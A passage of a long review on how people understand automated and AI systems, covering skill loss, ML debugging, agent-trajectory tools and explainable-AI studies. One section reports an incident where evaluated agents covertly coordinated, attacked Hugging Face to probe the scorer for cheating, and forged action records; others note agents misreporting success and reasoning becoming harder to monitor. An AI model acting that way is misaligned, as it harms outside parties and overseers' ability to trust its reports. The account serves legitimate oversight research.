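But a long record of running a process may be poor evidence about new equipment. The Aratere had been in service for about 26 years, but its steering controls had been in use for only three weeks. The 83 crossings made with those controls were good evidence about routine transfers and almost none about emergencies. Autonomous mining is also young. The Sustainable Minerals Institute's *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (2024) counted 1,070 autonomous haul trucks worldwide in 2022, up 39% in a year. The trade magazine Mine reports that Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, finished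 converting its 78 trucks to autonomous operation only in late 2025.

Regulators have tried to make up for the lack of practice with rules. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), US nuclear operators must practise specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. An aviation regulator encouraged pilots to keep up their manual flying, but its auditor found that nobody was measuring how much they did. Drills held at fixed intervals can also come too late after a system is updated. Crews on New Zealand ships must hold emergency steering drills at least every three months, but the Aratere ran aground before its crew had held one on the new system.

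### Do AI assistants restore understanding?

The case for AI assistants is that they could restore some of the understanding of the process that operators lost through automation. An operator could ask why an alarm sounded, what maintenance changed last night, or when the plant last behaved like this. The answers often exist already, but they are spread across logs, manuals and other people's shift notes.

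Researchers mostly test such tools by measuring how well people perform with them. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) put 92 people, many of them chemical engineering students, in a simulated formaldehyde plant and gave one of four groups an AI system to support its decisions. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compared a chat assistant with graphical displays for manufacturing decisions, and measured accuracy, speed and mental workload. Studies like these can show whether an assistant helps during a task, but not what an operator who has used one for a year could do without it.

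Bainbridge warned that people who follow computer advice react more slowly than people who work out the actions themselves, and that they get no practice in thinking the problem through. Bainbridge also suspected that operators would remember less about a process if a display explained it so well that they didn't have to think.

The best-known evidence of such harm comes from medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of experienced doctors who had begun using AI to find growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, their detection rate fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have lost skill, but the study was observational, so a change in their effort or their patients could also explain the fall. An earlier randomised trial found that the same type of AI didn't improve detection.

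There is some evidence that AI assistance weakens unaided skill, though none of it comes from a control room. There is even less evidence that assistants restore industrial workers' understanding, because the experiments haven't measured it. The same assistant could have both effects. It might show an operator which valve changed overnight while leaving them less able to diagnose a fault alone.

The Aratere case suggests that an assistant's benefits are limited by what its sources cover. An assistant that relied on the ferry's manual could not have told the crew about the 2-degree condition, because the manual didn't cover the ship's own set-up. Someone would first have had to get that information from Kongsberg, and a crew that had it would have needed the assistant much less. A plant could test whether an assistant builds or erodes skill by giving it to some crews before others, then testing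 them all on simulated faults with the assistant switched off.

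## How do developers find out what their own systems do?

The Aratere's crew could have asked Kongsberg about the 2-degree condition, because engineers had built it into the steering controls. The developer of a learned system may be unable to answer such a question, because training sets the model's parameters and nobody writes its rules. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a site about the inner workings of language models such as the company's own Claude, states that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

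Looking directly at a model's parameters or training examples seldom helps developers understand it, according to *Chapter 1. Introduction*, the opening of an O'Reilly technical handbook. The chapter's example is a model for reading X-rays that did well in testing but was useless in practice. The developers had been careful, even removing the text labels from the images so that the model couldn't learn from them.

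Tests can miss such faults because the test data usually come from the same source as the training data. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2021) cite a well-known case in which a model learned from hospital records to identify high-risk pneumonia patients. It treated asthma as a sign of lower risk because patients with asthma had done better, but they had done better because hospitals gave them more intensive treatment. More records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern, so testing the model on them would not have revealed the fault.

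### From odd outputs to a tested cause

*What Did My AI Learn?*, by Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, treats finding out what a model has learned as a form of sensemaking with four stages. Data scientists collect instances of the model's behaviour, form schemas (ways of grouping or describing the instances), form hypotheses, and assess those hypotheses. A schema plays much the same role as a frame in the data/frame model.

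Suppose a vision model at the refinery checks the drone's photographs for rust on pipe joints, and an operator reports that the model missed obvious rust on two joints. To find out whether these are isolated mistakes or part of a pattern, the developer *collects instances* by gathering photographs of 200 rusted joints and the model's output for each. The model missed the rust on 30 of them.

The developer then *forms schemas* by sorting the photographs by features that might matter, such as lighting, camera angle and whether the joint is wet. Eighteen of the 30 missed joints are wet, so the developer *forms a hypothesis* that water prevents the model from detecting rust.

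To *assess* it, the developer also has to look at the joints the model got right. The model missed 18 of the 120 wet joints and 12 of the 80 dry ones, which is 15% of each group, so most of the missed joints are wet only because most of the 200 joints are wet.

Going back to the photographs, the developer notices a small blue tag hanging from many of the missed joints. Of the 200 joints, 24 have a tag, and the model missed 21 of those (88%), compared with nine of the other 176 (5%). The developer suspects that the model associates the tag with sound joints. Poor lighting could also explain the misses if the tagged joints are all in a dark corner of the plant, so the developer edits the photographs to test the effect of the tag alone. After the developer erases the tags, the model detects rust on 19 of the 21 joints it had missed. It then misses 41 of 50 rusted joints that it had previously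 caught, once the developer pastes a tag onto each.

The developer got a good hypothesis from counting, but needed the edited photographs to show that the tag itself causes the misses. A developer who had stopped at the first pattern would have collected more pictures of wet pipes and retrained the model on them, with little effect.

Software can do part of the sorting. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies the four stages to choosing between models. The developer runs several models on the same inputs, and a program groups the inputs by the predictions they received. A developer could use this to find the joints that only the newest version of the rust model misses, but would still have to look at the photographs to notice the tag.

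Cabrera and colleagues designed AIFinnity, a tool based on their framework, for analysing models that handle both images and text. They asked 10 data scientists to use it to choose an image-captioning model while thinking aloud. The workflow matched how the participants thought, and they discovered and checked a variety of model behaviours. This is modest support for the framework, because people using a tool laid out in four stages will tend to work in four stages. The study also can't show whether the participants would have found less without AIFinnity, since all ten used it.

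### What AI teams overlook at work

The data scientists in that study had a clear question and a model to examine. Developers in companies also have to make sense of other people's code, data and expectations. Wolf and Paine (2020), in *Sensemaking Practices in the Everyday Work of AI/ML Software Engineering*, followed four AI projects at a large technology company between 2017 and 2019, using interviews and, in the longer projects, observation.

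One developer, identified as Xavier, spent several days trying to run a teammate's code on his own computer. Both men were using Keras, a common library for building neural networks, so neither could see why the code kept failing. When Xavier complained about it in the office, a colleague asked which version of Keras he had. The latest release had broken a lot of older code. The two had not considered that "the same library" could mean different versions, much as Interislander's managers had misunderstood "like-for-like".

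Other developers were trying out a method for finding data that someone has tampered with to corrupt a model. The method sorts a neural network's internal responses to the data into clusters, and treats a much smaller cluster as a sign of tampering. One developer asked what would happen if half the data were bad. The clusters would then be about the same size, and the method might flag nothing. The developers knew the algorithm's name but couldn't see which conditions its inventors had tested, so they didn't know when to believe its output.

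Developers who started from a model that someone else had trained also had to investigate what it could do and what data it had been trained on. Many services chain several models, which makes errors harder to trace. If one model splits a contract into clauses and another classifies each clause, a wrong label may come from a bad split, in which case retraining the classifier would not fix the cause.

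In *Making sense of AI systems development*, Dolata and Crowston (2024) studied projects in which IBM and its clients built AI systems on IBM's Watson platform. Many were much harder than either side had expected. Project members struggled to work out what the technology, the data, the context and even the project itself meant for their work. They reported that they hadn't expected to need to make sense of several of the things that caused trouble. Dolata and Crowston trace many of the problems to the technology's dependence on large data sets and to the way it keeps changing as more data arrive. A team that plans an AI project like ordinary software may set aside no time to find out what its data contain.

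Unlike the Xerox team that Russell and colleagues studied, the participants in an energy-planning project in the Swedish city of Västerås didn't agree on what they were making. *Prospective Sensemaking in the Front End of Innovation of AI Projects* (Särner, Yström and colleagues, 2024) follows the project through meetings and interviews with 14 people. Between 2021 and 2023, a core team of 11 built a prototype AI tool for planning the electricity and heating of a new district. A planner would enter the mix of housing, solar panels and batteries, and the tool would predict carbon emissions and peak demand.

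The project managers made the municipality and the local energy company joint owners of the tool while it was still hypothetical. Neither had much expertise in AI, and the question of who should own the tool kept coming up in meetings. The municipality's staff thought the energy company should, because they relied on it for energy expertise. The company's staff thought the municipality mattered more, because only it could influence what other builders did in the district.

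Särner and colleagues found that the AI developers and the staff from the city and the energy company tried to make sense of different things at different times. Each group sometimes sought understanding and sometimes disengaged. The domain staff found it hard to see what AI could do for them. The developers could build a prediction, but its usefulness depended on who would act on it, and they couldn't work that out from their technical knowledge. Prototypes helped because they gave people who disagreed about an imagined tool something concrete to look at together.

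These studies describe a handful of organisations, and the researchers chose cases where they expected to find sensemaking. The studies show what teams can overlook, but not how often teams overlook it. Wolf and Paine's fieldwork also ended before developers began building AI agents in large numbers.

### Reading what an agent did

The developer of the rust model can examine each photograph and output separately. An AI agent works through many steps towards a goal, so its developers have to follow the full record of its observations, reasoning steps and actions, which they call a trajectory. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) that many failures are visible only in the trajectory. For example, an agent may misunderstand an instruction in its first step and show no sign of trouble until it gets stuck in a loop much later.

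Finding out why an agent failed is harder than debugging ordinary software for two reasons. The record of a long run can exceed 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and most of them have nothing to do with the failure. The agent may also behave differently when the developer runs it again on the same task, so if the failure disappears after a change to the instructions, the developer can't tell from one run whether the change fixed it.

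Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who had agents do research for them, in runs lasting from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. They mostly used agents rather than developing them, but they could read code and logs. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why.

Some of the hidden decisions had ruined the results. One participant discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another described a faulty if-statement that invalidated an entire experiment, which they caught only because they knew the field well enough to find the result suspicious. A third had confirmed that the agent followed the agreed plan, but later found an error in how it had carried it out.

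### Three tools for reading trajectories

Suh and colleagues then built Atlas, which turns a trajectory into a tree with the research goal at its root. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Users can also view the papers, hypotheses and findings from a run as a table, timeline or graph, and trace each item back to the step that produced it. In a study published in October 2026, 14 researchers each reviewed two completed runs on their own research questions, one in Atlas and one in an ordinary chat window with a file viewer.

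AgentStepper (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) works more like a traditional debugger. Developers can pause an agent, go through its actions one at a time, edit its instructions and see how it has changed the code. In their study of 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates, Hutter and Pradel gave six AgentStepper and the other six raw logs. Everyone answered 14 questions about one agent's trajectory, then looked for a bug in each of two other agents.

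Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, a dashboard for watching and redirecting several agents. Eight people answered questions about two trajectories, using AgentGUI for one and an existing dashboard for the other.

The three trials measured different things, and only two of them tested whether people understood the agent.

| Tool | People | Measured performance (with tool / without) | Reported experience (with tool / without) |
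|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | 14 | Not tested | Workload 8.8 / 12.0 out of 20 |
| AgentStepper | 12 | Comprehension score 67% / 64%; bugs found in 6 of 10 / 2 of 12 attempts | Frustration 2.4 / 5.4 out of 7 |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Correct answers 93% / 80%; time per question 90 / 145 seconds | Lower mental demand, effort and frustration |

The AgentStepper trial shows why the last two columns need to be separate. On the comprehension task, participants with the tool felt significantly more successful than those with raw logs, but their scores were only three percentage points higher, and scores varied widely in both groups. A developer who relied on the feeling of success would have overestimated how much the tool improved their understanding.

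The result for finding bugs is more promising but weaker than Hutter and Pradel suggest. They report a statistically significant difference on both bugs. For each bug, three of five people with the tool found it, compared with one of six without, after they excluded one person who already knew the agents. An exact test on those numbers gives p = 0.24, so a gap that large could easily arise by chance. Pooling the two bugs gives p = 0.07, but this treats each person's two attempts as independent.

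The reason the tool helped with one of the bugs is more convincing than the statistics. A software-repair agent had failed to apply its change to the code, but the log contained a success message. People with AgentStepper could see that the code hadn't changed, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own report. The drone operators whom Parnell and colleagues interviewed also wanted a source of information besides the system's own report.

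AgentStepper has a similar weakness because it uses a language model to condense each event into one sentence. If the summary leaves out the important detail, the developer may never open the full message.

AgentGUI has the best evidence of measured improvement, because people using it were both faster and more accurate. But the quiz was mostly about looking things up, such as what files the agent had produced and how long it had spent on each part of the task, and it included guidance on where to find the information. People could answer such questions without being able to judge whether the agent had made a sensible decision. The difference in accuracy was also partly due to an unusually low score of 50% with the older dashboard.

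Participants in the Atlas study rated Atlas higher than the chat window for showing what the agent had decided and why (a median of 6.0 against 3.8). The chat window contained the same account of the directions the agent had rejected, so the difference came from layout rather than extra information. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that people checked the work more accurately with Atlas.

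Six participants then used Atlas for about a week, and one of them corrected a mistake with it. A summary in the chat had suggested that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended data. Two others looked for the reasons behind a decision and found only a record of what the agent had done.

### Reconstructing the motives of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI invited METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to find out why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research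 concluded after six days on OpenAI's premises.

They had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They used these to try to work out the agents' motives. A motive here means the goal that best accounts for what an agent wrote and did, and the term needn't imply that the agent felt anything.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, although the obvious explanation was that they were trying to steal the answers to their tasks. Stolen answers would have added little, because many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and were confident of this. Within hours of making contact, they had also worked out how to produce the answer that the scorer would look for.

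The agents still didn't submit those answers, because they believed the scorer would read the record of each run and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. They got this idea from a paper about the evaluation. Groups of agents therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. They hoped to find records of other runs there that would show how the scoring was done. Their interest in Hugging Face fell sharply after many runs ended and the search had turned up nothing useful about the scorer.

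The belief was false. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents could have cheated successfully with the answers they already had. Someone who knew only how the scorer really worked would have found their behaviour baffling. The investigators could explain it only after they had worked out what the agents wrongly believed about the scorer, just as accident investigators had to work out what the Patriot crews believed about a symbol on a screen.

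The written reasoning also contained evidence about why agents joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but took part because they thought the research would be useful to all of them and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined.

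The investigators also had to revise their own understanding. They first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to the others. They might not have discovered this if OpenAI hadn't invited them back and given them a fuller set of transcripts.

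Three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they had other AI agents do much of the reading. METR calls those reading agents "often-unreliable", and its figures depend on how it instructed them. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents in the transcripts had shown a clear interest in tampering with their own records. Earlier, looser definitions gave about 50%.

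Some agents had also falsified parts of the evidence. METR found false records of actions in about 7% of the transcripts. These false records were all small tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to detect, and the automated search missed at least one case that the investigators knew about. The agents did not seem inclined to alter their written reasoning, which makes it somewhat safer evidence than the record of their actions.

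Written reasoning may still leave out what drove a decision. The developer of the rust model could erase the blue tag and see whether the output changed. An equivalent test here would be to tell the agents truthfully how the scorer worked, run them again, and see whether they still attacked Hugging Face. This would be the strongest way to assess METR's account of the motives, but METR couldn't query the main model involved. The account is a well-supported hypothesis, based on several kinds of evidence that agree.

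### Looking inside the model

Investigators may have less written reasoning to work with in future. Lindsey (December 2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. Developers therefore want to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it works.

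Developers study how their systems work internally through interpretability research. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain a neural network fully, by breaking it down into parts that people can understand and describing how those parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing its causes. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

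Developers are having more success translating a model's internal activity into text. One technique, the Jacobian lens, is meant to show which concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. Researchers average these tables over many positions in a large body of text and use the result to estimate which words a pattern of activity is pushing the model towards. If someone asks a model for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a good lens should show "France" before the model answers "Paris", even though the model never writes "France".

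Researchers can also use such a question to check the lens, because they know which intermediate step to expect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activity into clusters and largely discards those that give poor readings. It revealed the intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, though they describe the result as preliminary.

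Anthropic already bases some of the monitors for its deployed models on tools that translate activity into text. But Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. A translation can be fluent but wrong, and in a real investigation nobody knows the right reading in advance. For now, developers can use translations to form hypotheses, then test them by changing something and running the model again, much as the rust model's developer did with the count of blue tags.

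### What developers and operators each know

Developers can find out what data a system learned from, what changed between versions and which tests it failed. They can also rerun a case with one detail changed, which few operators can do. This knowledge doesn't automatically reach operators. The Army had seen Patriot misclassify tracks in tests, but the crews who had to decide whether to fire never heard about it.

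Operators know what normal work looks like, which errors are serious and whether a result makes sense. The researcher who caught the faulty if-statement knew the subject well enough to doubt the result before looking at the code. Operators also know what they were trying to achieve, which a trajectory may not record. Developers can learn some of this, as the Auto-GCAS engineers did by measuring when pilots pulled up, but only if they know what to ask.

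In the refinery example, the developer has proved that a blue tag makes the model miss rust, but doesn't know what the tag is for. Any inspector at the plant could explain that inspectors hang one on each joint that passes inspection. Nearly all the tagged joints in the training photographs were therefore sound, and the model learned to associate the tag with a joint in good condition. The joints it missed had rusted since their last inspection. The inspectors have known about the tags for years, but had no reason to think that the tags would affect a camera system.

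## Do explanations from the machine help people understand it?

If the rust model had shown the refinery's inspectors which parts of each photograph affected its answers, one of them might have noticed the blue tag and told the developer what it was for. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) build displays of this kind. They did much of their early work in a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran around 2020.

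The word "explanation" covers several kinds of information. Transparency means showing what a machine is doing and what it plans to do, such as a message that the refinery's drone is about to turn back. A local explanation gives the reason for one output or action, for example that the drone turned back here because its map has a no-fly area. A global explanation describes how the machine works in general and where it fails. For instance, the drone follows whichever map someone loaded last, even if that map is wrong.

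The message would have removed the drone operator's surprise without revealing the cause. The local explanation would have spared the operator days of wrong guesses about the wind. Only the global explanation would have prepared the operator for the next contractor with a new map.

### Explaining as something people do for themselves

Early in the DARPA programme, researchers described explanation in four steps: the system generates an explanation, the user receives it, the user understands it, and performance improves. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (2023), by Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and colleagues, criticises this as "spoon feeding" because it leaves out how the user comes to understand anything. In their view, people explain the machine to themselves by comparing cases, guessing at a rule and looking for exceptions, and the machine can only supply material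 for this. This view fits the finding that explaining something improves learning.

For example, a heat map could have drawn an inspector's attention to the blue tag, but the inspector would still have had to connect the tag with the habit of tagging joints that pass inspection. The model had no information about that habit, so it could not have supplied the connection.

Hoffman, Klein and Mueller also doubt that any explanation can be complete, because a fully accurate account of a complex system would be as complex as the system. They think the distinction between local and global explanations is less sharp than it seems, because people often explain a complicated system through particular cases, and listeners treat each case as a hint about the whole.

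### The Explanation Scorecard

The same paper ranks explanations on a seven-level scale, the Explanation Scorecard, by how much they support this kind of reasoning.

| Level | What the rust model's users might get | A system from the research literature |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Features | A heat map of the parts of the photograph that affected the answer | Heat maps for a program that recognises objects such as volcanoes and coffee cups |
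| 2. Successes | Photographs of rust that the model found | Correctly labelled photographs of a bird and a dog, with heat maps |
| 3. Failures | Photographs of rust that it missed | Heat maps for a likely and an unlikely label of the same photograph |
| 4. Reasoning | A rule that approximates how the model decides | Short if-then rules for predicting which patients will return to hospital |
| 5. Diagnosis of failures | A statement that the tag caused the misses | A tool for working out why a self-driving car had an accident |
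| 6. Exploration | A way to erase the tag and see whether the answer changes | A statement that an applicant would have got a loan with an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000 |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to mark the tag as irrelevant, so that the model and its explanations improve | An image search that adjusts when users mark wrong results |

Level 3 matters because failures let people rule out a mistaken idea. An inspector who saw only successes might think the model looked for brown patches, and every new example would seem to confirm it. A photograph of an obviously brown joint that the model had passed would show that something else was involved.

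Three of the researchers tested the Scorecard by using it to rate 34 systems described in 33 articles. The first two raters agreed on only about half the systems. They discussed their differences, brought in a third rater and revised the definitions until all three agreed on everything. This shows that colleagues can agree on scores through discussion, but not that two people using the Scorecard independently would choose the same score. The paper describes two image-search systems in almost the same words but puts one at level 6 and the other at level 7.

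Eleven systems reached level 6 or 7. None received a final score of 5, the level for diagnosing failures, which is probably what an operator needs most. The accident tool in the table diagnosed failures but scored 6 because it also let users change the scenario.

The raters judged published descriptions and no users took part, so the order of the levels is a hypothesis about what helps people. Little evidence was available to test it, since only 11 of the 165 reports in the researchers' initial search discussed experiments with people.

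### What people bring to an explanation

In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) apply Karl Weick's theory of sensemaking to explainable AI. They argue that better explanations will never be enough, because what people take from an explanation depends on who they are and the situation they are in.

Identity is one influence on how people interpret a machine's explanation. Kaur and colleagues imagine a social media platform that removes posts by two people and gives each a list of reasons. Both people settle on the reason they find easiest to accept. One, a conservative opponent of COVID-19 vaccines, sees her predicted political affiliation on the list and considers no other reason. The other, a doctor who wanted to share medical information, assumes that the platform objected to graphic content, because the doctor can believe this and still feel like a responsible professional.

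Explanations can also miss the social context in which a system is used. Kaur and colleagues discuss a system for detecting diabetic eye disease, trained mostly on American data, that had problems in Thailand. Many clinics had no dedicated room for photographing eyes, so image quality varied. Patients who expected to wait weeks for a result hadn't planned for a same-day referral to a distant specialist. An explanation drawn from the model and its training data would not have covered either problem.

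The most serious problem for explanations may be that, as Weick claims, people prefer a plausible account to an accurate one. Kaur and colleagues give the example of a real model that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays partly from the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. A heat map of such an image highlights parts of the lungs as well as the markers. A radiologist who sees the lungs highlighted has a plausible explanation and little reason to look further. One who notices the bright edges might explain them away by supposing that the patient coughed and moved. This would be a knowledge shield like those of the lost pilot in Ohio.

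These cases are illustrations, and Kaur and colleagues say they could have other causes. But they support the general worry with a 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and others, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

### Transparency in flight and military tasks

Sadler, Battiste and colleagues tested whether transparency changes how much people check in an older NASA experiment, *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*. Twelve airline pilots played a ground operator who had to find new airports for six aircraft at a time, under time pressure. An automated planner recommended a runway for each aircraft. In some scenarios it gave only the recommendation, in others it added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, and in the rest it also gave its reasons. For half the aircraft, even the best runway was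 risky.

Pilots trusted the planner most when it gave reasons and least when it gave only a recommendation. When it showed more than the recommendation, they looked at the underlying weather report or landing chart 28–44% of the time, compared with 62–65% when it showed the recommendation alone. They also looked at alternative airports less often when it showed more, but only if it rated the risk as low.

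| What the planner showed | Explored alternatives, low-risk aircraft | Explored alternatives, high-risk aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| Plus the chance of success | 38% | 76% |
| Plus the reasons | 37% | 78% |

Nearly all the change in checking came from the single percentage, and the reasons had little or no further effect. The reasons may not have taught the pilots much either, since one pilot, interviewed afterwards, suggested that the planner make decisions in effectively the way it already did.

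The paper's abstract reports that transparency also made pilots agree with the planner more, but that effect wasn't statistically significant. The study also can't show whether it was wise to check less, because the planner's recommendation was always the best available by its own calculations, so pilots who stopped checking were never worse off for it.

Much of the military research uses a model called Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency, which adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. A display first shows the machine's goals and actions, then its reasons, then the outcome it predicts. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* reports two early studies of displays based on the model, in which operators performed better with more transparency. Their trust also rose, but showing uncertainty as well didn't raise it further.

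Studies disagree about whether transparency helps people reject wrong advice. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes experiments in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones when the automation was transparent. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managing uncrewed vehicles also used the automation more accurately when it was transparent, but information about its confidence didn't help. However, *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies in which transparency made people more willing to agree with the automation. In some of these, transparency didn't help people catch more of its errors, and in others they caught fewer.

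Gegoff and colleagues also ran an experiment with 142 students. On each of 120 missions, students had to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles by weighing travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. In half the missions, the system recommended a vehicle and was right 82.5% of the time. Some students saw only the basic map, while others also saw graphs of the system's calculations.

Students who had both recommendations and graphs chose correctly 91% of the time. They would have scored 82.5% by accepting every recommendation, and students without recommendations averaged 85%. In many experiments, the team does not outperform both the person alone and the machine alone.

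Gegoff and colleagues conclude that the graphs improved accuracy only when students also had recommendations. The evidence for "only" is weak, because the difference between the graphs' effect with recommendations and without them wasn't significant (p = 0.28). Recommendations also seem to have made students scrutinise the graphs slightly less, since students correctly judged whether the graphs were accurate in 93% of missions with recommendations and 94% without.

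More information can also hinder understanding. Vogl and colleagues gave Army aviators a panel showing automation settings and workload estimates, which added to what they had to read while doing four tasks at once. The panel increased the aviators' workload, and they understood the situation and anticipated events better without it (p = 0.005).

### How much explanations add to the answer

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 27 articles on classification tasks, in which people choose among set answers. It measures effects in standard deviations to make studies with different scoring comparable.

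People who had an AI's answers and explanations did better than people with no help, by 0.52 standard deviations. But people who had only the answers did almost as well. Explanations added just 0.09 standard deviations, so an average person with explanations would outperform about 54% of people who had only the answers, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect.

Even that small benefit may be an overestimate. Studies with a high risk of bias, for example because of unclear procedures for assigning people to groups, reported an average gain of 0.28. Studies with a low risk reported 0.05. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant.

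The results don't support the Scorecard either. Explanations of which features affected an answer (level 1) added 0.11, examples added 0.07, and counterfactuals (level 6) made no measurable difference (−0.02). The differences among the three were not significant.

This comparison isn't a fair test of the Scorecard, though. Haag measured accuracy on the task at hand and excluded studies that gave explanations afterwards to help people learn. A counterfactual might slow someone down on the current task and still improve their mental model for later ones. Users also do less work when they read a ready-made counterfactual than when they use a tool to try out changes. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that adding explanations to a system will make its users more accurate.

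Global explanations may help people judge their own abilities, a benefit that accuracy on individual cases doesn't measure. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts made predictions in their own field and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability to do the task, and so delegated more often and more effectively. By contrast, users of the AI writing assistant did worse if they had read how it worked. Unlike them, the experts had to decide who should do each task, which may have prompted them to compare the AI's abilities with their own.

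### The cost of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions when it lets a person check the AI's answer, and that few explanations do. If checking takes as much effort as doing the task, the person can either do the whole task or accept the answer without checking it.

Suppose the refinery's drone takes 400 photographs a day and the rust model reports rust in 20 of them. A box around each rusty patch lets an inspector confirm or reject a report in five seconds, so all 20 take less than two minutes. The model has found no rust in the other 380 photographs, so it has nothing to box. The inspector has to examine the joint in each one for perhaps 40 seconds to check that the model is right, which takes more than four hours in total, nearly as long as doing the job without the model.

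The boxes therefore make false alarms easy to catch but don't help the inspector catch missed rust, which was the entire blue-tag problem. A heat map that highlighted the tag would at least give the inspector a reason to be suspicious, though it wouldn't show whether the joint had rusted.

The experiments fit this account reasonably well. In Gegoff and colleagues' study, students could check the system's arithmetic against symbols on a map. One version of the graphs showed only the final scores, so a student who wanted to check a score had to recalculate it. The more detailed version showed a symbol for each factor the system had counted, so a missing symbol meant the system had overlooked something. The detailed graphs saved time because they made checking easier. Students using them took 15.7 seconds to make a correct decision, compared with 19.9 seconds for those using the simpler graphs,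 and reported less workload. Accuracy was about the same with both versions.

The NASA pilots had access to all the planner's data, but they had to open several menus to reach the weather reports and charts. They most often asked for fewer menus. When a low-risk rating appeared on the screen and the evidence was several clicks away, many pilots accepted the rating.

The difficulty of checking also helps explain why Cabrera and colleagues' warnings didn't help people spot fake hotel reviews. People couldn't confirm from a review alone whether its writer had stayed at the hotel.

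### Machines that explain themselves in words

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose and respond to follow-up questions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested a conversational assistant that explained an AI's advice. People who trusted the AI more followed its advice more, including when their own answer was correct and the advice was wrong. The researchers think the explanations partly caused this over-reliance by making people feel they understood the system and could trust it.

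They also tested whether participants knew how the AI used different features of each case. Those who did well on this test made better decisions with the AI. So feeling that one understood the AI and actually understanding it had different consequences, although these results are correlations and the participants who understood it may have been more capable to begin with.

A conversational explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match how the model reached its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that language models' accounts of themselves are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Studies cited in the paper found that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the account may describe a different process from the one that would have run without the request. The same model can also give different answers and explanations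 when asked the same question again. The paper concludes that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit these accounts.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, partly because it uses a different standard. It treats an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. The observer sees a question and the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly altered question. The paper finds that models' explanations help observers, which may be people or programs, make these predictions.

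Both papers could be right. Suppose the refinery replaces the rust model with a language model that can examine photographs. The new model calls a joint sound because "the paint is even and nothing is flaking". An inspector would then expect it to pass other joints with even paint and fail flaking ones. These predictions could be right for hundreds of ordinary joints even if the model was responding to the tag. But they would be wrong for flaking joints with a tag, where the inspector most needs a warning. An explanation can therefore improve predictions on average without revealing the error boundary. The inspector could test whether the model responds to the tag by erasing it from a photograph and asking again.

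An unfaithful explanation can still be useful for a single decision. If the model reports rust and mentions brown flakes at the lower left, the inspector can look there. *In Search of Verifiability* compares this with people who reach an answer by intuition and then construct an argument that others can check, even though it may not be how they got there. Faithfulness matters when the inspector wants to predict what the model will do with the next joint.

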